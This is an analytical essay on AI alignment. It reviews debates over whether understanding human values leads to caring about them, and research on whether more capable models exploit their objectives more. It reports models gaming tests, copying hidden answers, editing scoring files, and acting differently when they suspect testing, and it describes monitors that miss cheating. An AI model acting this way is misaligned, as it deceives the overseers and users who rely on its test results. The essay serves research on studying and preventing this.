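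asking first: 10 − 1 = 9.

If *p* is the agent's confidence in its best guess, asking is better whenever (1 − *p*) × 30 > 1, so the agent should ask unless it is at least about 97% sure. If the loss from a wrong repair were 200 instead of 30, that threshold would rise to 99.5%.

Now suppose the agent notices that the programmer rewrote a similar test last week to expect the new format. There was an 80% chance she would do this if the change was deliberate, and a 10% chance if she wanted the old format. The probability that the failing test is out of date therefore rises from 30% to 77%. That is now the agent's best guess, but acting on it is worth only about 3.2, compared with 9 for asking. If the agent also finds a note explaining the change and becomes 99% sure, acting is worth 9.7, and it no longer needs to ask. An agent that is better at interpreting evidence can therefore interrupt people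 less and still make fewer mistakes.

The programmer may also answer wrongly. If she is wrong with probability *e*, following her answer is worth 9 − 30*e*, and asking beats acting only when the agent's doubt, 1 − *p*, exceeds *e* by more than 1/30. An agent with 5% doubt therefore gains nothing from asking a programmer who is wrong 10% of the time. Not asking is correct if the agent's confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a bad model of the programmer, the agent will stop asking while it is still wrong. And if it never considered that she might want to drop the report altogether, it started with a probability of zero for that possibility, which no evidence can raise.

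Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning still requires designers to specify a list of possible goals and a model of human behaviour, though not the objective itself. Good prediction helps a great deal with this. The method also assumes that the robot is motivated to pursue the human's goals, because the game defines the robot's reward as the human's reward. The mathematics doesn't show how to train a system that actually has this motivation.

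### What GPT-4 changed

After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, people could ask it about the unstated parts of an intention and get sensible answers. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic.

Barnett's claim is about what he calls value identification, which means having an explicit function that people can consult about how good an outcome is. This is narrower than claiming that AI understands us. He points out that a system's understanding might be useless to people, because the system could lie or stay silent. He thought that GPT-4 was close to as reliable as an average person at judging outcomes, at least those described in text, and that its successors would serve as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim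 that GPT-4 cared about human values.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett accepted one reader's paraphrase of the post, which was that complex values had seemed to require a very long message to the machine, but now the message could be one line of code that calls GPT and asks what is good. Bensinger answered that a line of code that dials a random phone number and asks the same question is just as short, and nobody would think it had solved part of the problem. He is right that a short pointer isn't enough by itself. But a model, unlike a stranger on the phone, can read a coding agent's whole log and judge each of a million attempted repairs during training.

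The more basic reply predates GPT-4. Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* describes a system that starts weak and improves itself into a superintelligence. Its programmers write its objective at the beginning, when neither they nor it can state human values properly. Later it understands exactly what they should have written, but this changes nothing unless the original objective already required it to defer to what they meant. Barnett notes that the genie in this story cares about the objective it received and pursues it too exactly, rather than disobeying.

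Part of Bensinger's argument depends on timing, and the timing has turned out differently. In his argument, programmers must fix the objective before the machine understands language, but developers of language models do pretraining first and the training that shapes behaviour afterwards. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, and he quotes Bensinger as granting that neither he nor Yudkowsky foresaw abilities like GPT-4's arriving so early. Developers can now use a model that judges human intentions fairly well before they finish training anything dangerous. This doesn't affect the rest of Bensinger's argument, that a system can answer correctly and still not care.

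Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because complicated things are harder to get into a system's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions is a different and much easier task. He compared progress on prediction to better ball-bearings for a perpetual-motion machine.

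Soares raised a different doubt, about whether ordinary human judgement is a good enough target. He denied that people can directly single out concepts that would stay good under superintelligent optimisation, though he thought that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly. When Barnett asked for a prediction that could prove one of them wrong, Soares said he didn't expect a model trained only on text from before 1991 to invent such an indirect method if asked what superintelligent machines should do. He added that this would only tangentially test the ability he had in mind.

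Much of the exchange concerned what MIRI had originally claimed, and the old texts partly support both sides. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective "left out a bunch of other terms", which supports Barnett. But MIRI warned in a research agenda that Barnett also quotes that a system able to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them, and Soares made the same point in the abstract of his paper on value learning. Bensinger said that MIRI never considered an explicit value function an important part of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's broom example. The fairest reading is probably that MIRI expected trouble both in stating the goal and in instilling it, thought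 the second was worse, and never based its argument on machines failing to understand people.

### Can training turn understanding into motivation?

An AI's preferences may lag behind its beliefs. A system with false beliefs about chemistry or economics fails at tasks, so almost any training that rewards success will correct them. But a system with the wrong final goal can be just as good at chemistry. If it has worked out that its trainers want something else, it can do what they want for the time being, and training will then leave its goal uncorrected.

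Developers choose what training rewards. They can penalise cruelty or dishonesty as readily as mistakes in chemistry, and they can make the penalties more detailed as the model improves, but penalties only correct faults that somebody notices.

A better understanding of what people want doesn't necessarily make a system more likely to adopt it as a goal. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that what matters is how complex the desired goal is relative to the alternatives, given the system's model of the world. Suppose that training chooses among goals that fit the data equally well, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chances. To use invented numbers, "what people want" might take 1,000 bits to describe in a weak model and "what raters will approve" 990, while in a strong model they might take 30 and 20. Both goals are far easier to express in the strong model,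 but the wrong one is still favoured by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand. The gap could just as well narrow or favour the right goal, so the example shows only that a goal can become easier to express without becoming more likely to result from training.

In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expect a network to learn human values, and to use them in its decisions, well before it could threaten civilisation, because those values are pervasive in the training data and fairly simple to learn. They also argue that AI systems are "white boxes". A developer can calculate how each number inside a network contributes to an unwanted output and adjust all of them at once, whereas a parent or an employer can influence a person only from outside, by reward, punishment and example. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which Steven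 Byrnes considered far too low in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), replied that having a network's numbers is far from understanding what goes on inside it, and that research into this is slow. Pope answered that this missed the point, because gradient-based training changes a network effectively whether or not anyone understands it. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open what the network is being changed towards. Suppose that during training a rater presses an approval button exactly when the rater is happy. Training adjusts the network towards outputs that get the button pressed, and a network that values the button fits the data as well as one that values the rater's happiness.

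The argument about order is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith makes a similar point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), which questions whether AI systems will end up with alien motivations. He observes that current models need human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in their development. He grants that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them. Still, the model already has a concept of honesty when training begins to reward honest-looking behaviour, so training can build on it. This was not true of the machine in Bensinger's essay. Critics of Belrose and Pope objected, with some justification, that their examples showed systems evaluating actions morally rather than caring about the result.

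It is also unclear what evidence would settle this question. Another participant in the Barnett thread asked people who say GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences how they know this, and what they would expect to see if it were false. A third participant thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the open problem is getting powerful systems to care robustly. He meant that the caring should carry over to new situations, exclude rival goals such as winning approval, and survive much more optimisation pressure.

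### The model as judge

Developers can use a model's understanding of a goal without first settling whether the model cares about that goal. They have the model judge outputs against written principles and train on its judgements. Bai and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced this method in *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and reinforcement learning uses these choices in place of human ratings. Bai and colleagues used this method to train for harmlessness and kept human raters for helpfulness.

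*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models to apply a written safety policy. The developers show a model the policy and have it reason about how the policy applies to a request. A judge model that can also read the policy selects the good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on those examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, again with a judge that can read the policy.

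In both cases the specification is a short text plus a reader's ability to interpret it. This is the clearest practical sense in which capability makes goals easier to specify, since the text would be useless to a model that couldn't follow it. But the judge's score is still a proxy objective, with its own errors. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of harmful repairs. An agent that submits one harmful repair has a 2% chance of getting it through. With the same judge, an agent that tries 200 different ones has a 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%, chance of getting at least one through, if the judge's errors are independent.

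So the judge has to improve along with the system. It has some advantages, because it can take one narrow question at a time, spend more computation on it and read the agent's logs. Using a copy of the system as the judge makes the two equally capable, but the copy is likely to share the system's blind spots. A copy that could spot a subtle cheat would also have to be motivated to report it, so the question about motivation applies to the judge too. Barnett accepted that people would still need better ways to supervise superintelligent systems, because a specification as good as human judgement might go wrong in strange ways under extreme optimisation. David Krueger, in the same discussion, added that a system might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has more ways to exploit any remaining difference between its values and people's.

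### Written constitutions

Recent AI constitutions rely heavily on the model's understanding. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a short list of absolute prohibitions but consists mostly of explanations of reasons, in the hope that the model will apply them to cases nobody foresaw. Anthropic says that Claude also uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Twenty years ago, such a text would have been useless as a specification because no program could have acted on it.

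Even long documents leave gaps, and capable readers don't all fill them in the same way. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as a company's profits and fairness to its customers. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. The disagreements often occurred where the written principles conflicted or gave too little guidance, and the models that acted as judges frequently disagreed about whether an answer complied. The models understood the principles in the ordinary sense, but the principles didn't contain an answer, so somebody still had to decide on one.

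The most informative experiment on motivation is in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models on a written policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In tests unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Training on a written principle had therefore changed how the models acted in unfamiliar situations, which is more than improving their understanding. But after training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

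Mitchell and Barnett have the stronger argument about understanding what people want in the kinds of situation that people often write about, but Soares's doubt about outcomes far outside human experience hasn't been resolved. Bensinger and Yudkowsky have established that knowing what people want doesn't guarantee caring about it, but they haven't established that training usually fails to connect the two. Belrose and Pope give reasons to expect that training will connect them, and the experiments show that it can change a model's behavior a great deal. Nobody has yet shown that the changed behavior would last in a model that was sure no one was checking.

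## Do more capable models exploit their objectives more or less?

A model that reasons better is better at finding exploits but also better at understanding what people want, and only experiments can show which effect is stronger. In some experiments exploitation rose with capability, in others it fell, and in at least one capability made little difference. Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different definitions of "capability" and "exploit".

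### Larger networks in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each setting and a total of nine flawed versions, or proxies. Each agent trained only on a proxy, so the researchers could track the proxy and the true reward separately. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the network. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. As a check, they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

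In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, with little warning in the results for smaller networks.

One of the abrupt cases involves cars joining a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learn to merge their car into the traffic, while larger ones learn to stop it on the ramp, which can make the average speed higher. Suppose that 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and that letting one more car in would slow all 20 to 27. If that car stops instead, the other 19 stay at 30 and the average over all 20 is 28.5, but the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

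Whether the true reward fell seems to depend on the kind of flaw in the proxy. It fell in one case out of four when the proxy covered the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and in four out of five when the proxy measured the wrong thing or measured only one stretch of road. Nine cases are too few to settle this, but the pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about objectives that leave something out. Greater capability also helped in some cases. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew so much better that they also scored more real points.

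These agents started out knowing nothing about roads or commuters and received no instructions, so they had no way to work out what the designers meant. The experiment therefore tests only the pessimistic half of the argument. Which agents count as worse also depends on the true reward the researchers chose. In the COVID-19 case, the larger network kept both hospital use and restrictions low by acting early. It counts as worse because the true reward includes a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public sees a reason for them, but some people would prefer its policy.

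### A stand-in for human raters

Developers usually train language models against a learned score rather than a hand-written formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model optimises such a score too hard. Asking people to rate everything would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and its "gold" score was defined as the true one. The researchers used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against one of them.

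They tried two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far optimisation has moved it. The gold score *R*, counted from zero at the start, followed

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

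reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can easily calculate the number of candidates beyond which the curve falls. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

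| Candidates | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With 24 million candidates, the chosen answer is no better than a single random one, though the small reward model rates it very highly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on 60,000 and found that it still fit the results. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results.

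A larger reward model, which judges the answers, produced better gold scores. In the example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak gold score from 1 to 1.25 and moves it from 147 candidates to about 1,400. The size of the model writing the answers made little difference to how much optimisation exploited the reward model. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance and had nearly identical gaps between proxy and gold scores.

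This result is about two sizes of an old model that could only write text. It had no tools, files or access to the scoring code, so it could cheat only by writing something the reward model misjudged. The curves seem fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which hints that weakness can cause exploitation too. It is less clear how the number of human comparisons affects the curve. Gao and colleagues found that more data helps but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they did not find an explicit law for it.

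### When the tests contradict the instructions

Coding agents have more to exploit because they can sometimes edit the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered existing programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written description. They told the agents to follow the description when the two conflict and not to change the tests. An agent that follows these instructions will fail the tests, so they count every pass as an exploit.

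Among the eight models compared, the more capable ones generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the tasks set in real code repositories when the tests had one wrong expected value, and on 54% when the tests contradicted one another. Among the Claude models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cheating was much rarer on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value.

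The wording of the instructions sometimes mattered far more than the choice of model. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the same change cut the rate from above 85% to 33%. One version of the loose instructions asked the agent to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which is impossible, so some of that "cheating" was a reasonable guess at what the user would want. On these problems, clearer instructions prevented most of the cheating when the model was able to follow them. They helped much less on the repository tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even under strict instructions and 66% under looser ones. Letting the models flag a task for a human worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had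 much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhong and colleagues count an exploit only when it succeeds, so a weak agent that tries to fool the tests and fails is scored the same as an honest one. Some of the rise in exploits with capability may therefore come from models getting better at cheating rather than attempting it more often. Cheating was also harder to detect on larger tasks. Language models that monitored the agents' records caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks.

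### When an honest solution exists

Most real tasks are possible, but an agent may take a shortcut anyway. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Each workspace contained realistic shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could copy or a check it could skip. Thaman scored correctness and exploitation separately, because an agent that copies the right answer is correct but has still exploited the task.

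Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table lists six of the models, with a second exploit rate for harder variants of the same tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
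| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Skill at these tasks is not the main reason some models exploit their objectives more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 are almost equally good at the tasks, but one exploited nothing and the other did so about one time in eight. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation is only about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

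Thaman suggests that differences in training may explain why some models exploit more than others. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and R1-Zero's exploit rate is more than 20 times as high. This is the best comparison in the study, though it doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the later training. Thaman also reports that, among models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited more. That evidence is weaker because it depends on Thaman's own sorting of the models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as more reasoning-focused than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

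The hard variants keep the same shortcuts but take more work to solve honestly. Successful honest solutions needed a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, and all 13 models exploited the shortcuts more often. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are small enough to be chance, but an increase in all 13 models is too consistent to be chance. Protecting the scoring files and tightening the checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate almost unchanged. This is encouraging because it didn't require changing the models, but Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

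In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found much the same in text games. They gave agents a small file system with planted exploits, including a hidden file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code, so that software could record every use. Average hack rates for 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between a model's average hack rate and how often it wins without hacking is about 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B.

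A model's overall rate also combines very different rates for different exploits. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. It is therefore hard to speak of a single tendency to exploit that rises or falls with capability. The count is also a little strict, because opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent was only looking around.

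In a separate experiment with five models and five levels of difficulty, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games got harder. Forbidding hacking reduced it but did not end it. When an agent kept its memory between games, a first hack made further hacks almost certain.

### When the tests pass and the program doesn't work

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build whole programs from a written description. There are 30 tasks, and the reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a small data parser to 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent can see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then use the same features in combination. A database, for example, might have to join two tables, group the result and filter it in one query, where the visible tests check each operation alone. The measure is

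gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but the gaps never reached zero. The gaps also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, or about 8 points for each doubling. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

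The most blatant exploit was a "compiler" that stored the right outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the fake one. In this case, the selection contributed at least as much to the failure as the agent's goals did. In general, more searching didn't close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and for some agents it widened it.

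Deliberate exploits like that were rare, though. The usual failure was a program whose features worked alone but failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which fits their definition because the agent optimised the visible tests and missed the specification. But a human programmer who tried hard and lacked the skill would leave the same gap. Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to the hidden failure rate. The smaller gaps of stronger models therefore mostly mean that those models are better programmers.

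Users who trust the visible tests end up with a broken program less often when the model is stronger. That is useful to know whether or not the failures come from cheating, but it is only weak evidence about whether stronger models are more or less inclined to cheat.

### Why the findings differ

Suppose an agent exploits a task only when it can't solve it honestly. Let *f* be the chance that it can't solve the task honestly, *g* the chance that it then finds a working exploit, and *w* the chance that it uses that exploit. Its exploit rate is *f* × *g* × *w*. Greater capability should lower *f* and raise *g*, while training strongly influences *w*. The numbers below are invented.

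| Agent and tasks | *f* | *g* | *w* | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, ordinary tasks | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Middling agent, ordinary tasks | 40% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| Strong agent, ordinary tasks | 5% | 95% | 50% | 2% |
| Strong agent, harder tasks | 50% | 95% | 50% | 24% |
| Strong agent, impossible tasks | 100% | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Strong agent trained not to exploit, harder tasks | 50% | 95% | 2% | 1% |

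On ordinary tasks, the rate of cheating rises and then falls as agents become more capable, although they are equally willing to cheat. A researcher would therefore find that cheating increases with capability if they tested only the weak and middling agents, but that it decreases if they tested only the middling and strong ones.

ImpossibleBench fixes *f* at 100%, which removes the main way that capability helps, so stronger models tend to look worse there, as expected. SpecBench's gap is close to *f* alone, so stronger models look better. The difficulty experiments in the other two benchmarks raise *f* for a given model without changing the exploits, and exploitation goes up. The formula doesn't account for agents taking shortcuts when they could have done the work. Thaman describes a run in which o3 copied the answers from an index file in two steps, when the honest route takes about eight.

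People tend to give better models harder work, which pushes *f* back up. With these numbers, the strong agent exploits twice as often on harder tasks as the middling agent did on ordinary ones, even though it is better in every respect. If capability levelled off, *g* would stop rising, but people could still raise *f* by assigning harder tasks, and developers could still change *w* through training.

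The clearest evidence on training comes from a deliberately simple experiment, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It gave small open models an arithmetic puzzle that they could either solve or get around by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, a stronger model, before the same reinforcement learning. Roughly 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, showed o4-mini cheating, because the researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the checks. Most of the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up cheating heavily, one of them on more than 96% of puzzles.

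Model size also affected cheating here, but not consistently. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, while most smaller models did not cheat until the share of cheating examples rose to between 5% and 20%. One of the two models that cheated without any examples had only 3 billion parameters. But a couple of hundred cheating examples were enough to make models that had not cheated do so habitually, which is a larger effect than any these studies attribute to capability.

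### A comparison that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of capability, a developer would have to train several sizes of one model on the same data with the same rewards. Comparing models from different companies, or a company's new model with its old one, doesn't isolate it because the training usually differs too.

Each model would then attempt two sets of tasks. The first would be the same for all models. The second would be matched to each model's ability, so that the model solves, say, half of the tasks honestly when no exploit is available. The matched set holds *f* at 50%, so any remaining trend must come from *g* or *w*. To tell them apart, the researchers would record failed attempts to exploit as well as successful ones, and in some runs they would show the model the exploit, which sets *g* to nearly 100%. Repeating the experiment with two kinds of training would show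 whether training matters more than size.

If exploitation rose with size on the matched tasks even when every agent had seen the exploit, larger models would be more willing to cheat, which would count against the hope that understanding leads to better motives. If it rose only when agents had to find the exploit themselves, larger models would just be better at finding exploits, and better-protected tests would help a lot. None of these benchmarks includes the full comparison. Thaman's DeepSeek pair comes closest on training, and his hard variants come closest on difficulty. Khalifa and colleagues controlled the training data most carefully but used models far smaller than the leading ones. The newest models in any of the benchmarks date from the first half of 2026.

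### Consistent errors and random ones

An exploit is a consistent kind of failure, since the agent reliably does the wrong thing because it scores well. Agents also fail haphazardly, and a system that fails that way isn't pursuing a wrong goal with any persistence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure dominates as models improve. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts,

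error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no pattern.

On a single pass-or-fail test, an agent that fails with probability *q* has an error of *q*, a squared bias of *q*² and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), so its error-incoherence is 1 − *q*. This is 0.1 for an agent that fails 90% of the time and 0.9 for one that fails 10% of the time.

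The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real code, and answering questions about AI safety. In all of them, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. This could be partly because models reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The answers from longer attempts varied more but were about equally accurate.

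Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed the same or fell as size increased, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function, and bias shrank faster than variance as these networks grew. They concluded that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

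Critics objected to that conclusion and to the measure. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM points out that a model can be almost perfectly "incoherent" and almost never wrong, because the measure is variance's share of the error, not the amount of error. This is true in the pass-or-fail case, where an agent that fails one time in a hundred scores 0.99. He also argues that larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the small networks in the imitation task missed the target because they lacked the ability to hit it, which is not evidence about wrong goals. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of the criticism, and Sohl-Dickstein, the senior researcher on the project, revised the accompanying blog post to make the definition of the measure clear. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence",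 while an earlier abstract used "incoherence".

The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, though its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. If so, the scatter in the answers comes from the questions and would appear no matter who answered them.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe their own tasks had little of the second kind, because a multiple-choice question has a right answer. Near the end of the paper, they worry that where the objective is badly specified, the second kind would come to dominate, since greater capability shrinks the other sources of error. Suppose a weak model has a variance of 0.2, a bias of 0.3 from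 poor training and a bias of 0.1 from a bad objective. Its error is (0.3 + 0.1)² + 0.2 = 0.36, and more than half of that is random. A perfect optimiser of the same objective has an error of only 0.1² = 0.01, all of it systematic.

Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles have the flawed objective that these tasks lacked, and the failures there were far from random. The worst-affected model still cheated 85% of the time when its answers were sampled with some randomness, which puts its error-incoherence at 0.15 or less. Majority voting can correct occasional errors, but it makes errors this consistent more frequent. If a model gives a wrong answer in 15% of independent runs, a majority vote over five runs reduces that to under 3%. If it cheats in 85% of runs, the same vote picks the cheat 97% of the time.

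## Is there a level of capability at which the problem changes?

A plateau in AI capability makes the alignment problem easier only if it comes below the level at which the problem becomes severe. For example, a coding agent that cheats in ways a reviewer can spot might become capable enough that nobody can detect its cheating. Researchers disagree about where such a level is and whether the change there would be sudden.

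### Which problems arise at which level

People who disagree about how hard alignment is are often picturing different systems. One is thinking of a system less capable than a person, another of a system about as capable as people at every important task, and a third of a system far more capable than people. Each level of capability has its own mix of problems.

| Problem | Less able than people | About as able | Far more able |
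|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding people, or causing accidents while learning | Common | Less common | Rare |
| Not knowing how it would behave in unusual cases | Usual | Likely | It probably knows, but may not answer honestly |
| Plans to gain influence that people can't follow | Probably too weak to succeed | A real concern | A severe concern |
| Reasoning in concepts people can't grasp | Possible, but people can restrict it | Possible | Restricting it may cost a lot of performance |

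The problems that fade as AI becomes more capable are mostly about understanding, while those that grow are about motivation and verification. Competence doesn't prevent every kind of accident. An agent has a reason to find a safer way of learning if it realises its current one endangers its own aims, but it has no such reason to change a plan that it realises will harm bystanders unless it cares about them. An agent may also learn to do something before it learns to do it safely. Even an agent more careful than any human engineer could cause a disaster if it takes on work far more dangerous than any engineer would attempt.

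Some researchers think the core problem at every level of capability is that the system could have done what people wanted and did something else. Weak systems are easier to live with because a person can step in at the right moment and because their mistakes do less harm. That seems right, but it means the remedies still depend on the level. Carlsmith, for example, has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem for "full-blown superintelligences". If AI levelled off well below that, nobody would need to solve his version of the problem.

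### How hard for which task?

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands on a suggestion by Chris Olah of Anthropic that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Its scale ranks the possibilities by what success would require. At level 1, ordinary training produces good behaviour unless somebody chooses a plainly bad goal. Careful human feedback is enough at level 2, and feedback from models, as in constitutional AI, is enough at level 3. At levels 4 to 6, people need more help to judge what a system is doing, including AI assistants, research by AI systems and tools for examining a network's internal workings. At level 7, systems routinely defeat oversight, and developers have to experiment on potentially catastrophic ones to learn how they do it. At level 8, abilities jump so suddenly that such experiments are useless or unsafe, and developers need a theory in advance.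 At level 9, developers have to abandon deep learning, and at level 10 no approach works.

Where the problem falls on this scale depends on the system and the task. Human feedback may be enough for a coding agent that makes small repairs while a reviewer reads every line. If the same agent writes a million lines a week, the reviewer can't keep up, and the developer needs something from level 4 or above.

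The scale's definition of the alignment problem sets a vague target for capability. The systems must be powerful enough to reduce the risks from other AI systems that are misused or unaligned. That could mean automating cyber defence, or something as ambitious as designing machines that copy themselves. People who expect very dangerous rival systems tend to think that the defensive systems must be very powerful, and that very powerful systems need elaborate feedback. They therefore disagree with optimists partly about what AI will have to do. A plateau in capability that limited every developer would lower the target, because the rival systems would be weaker too.

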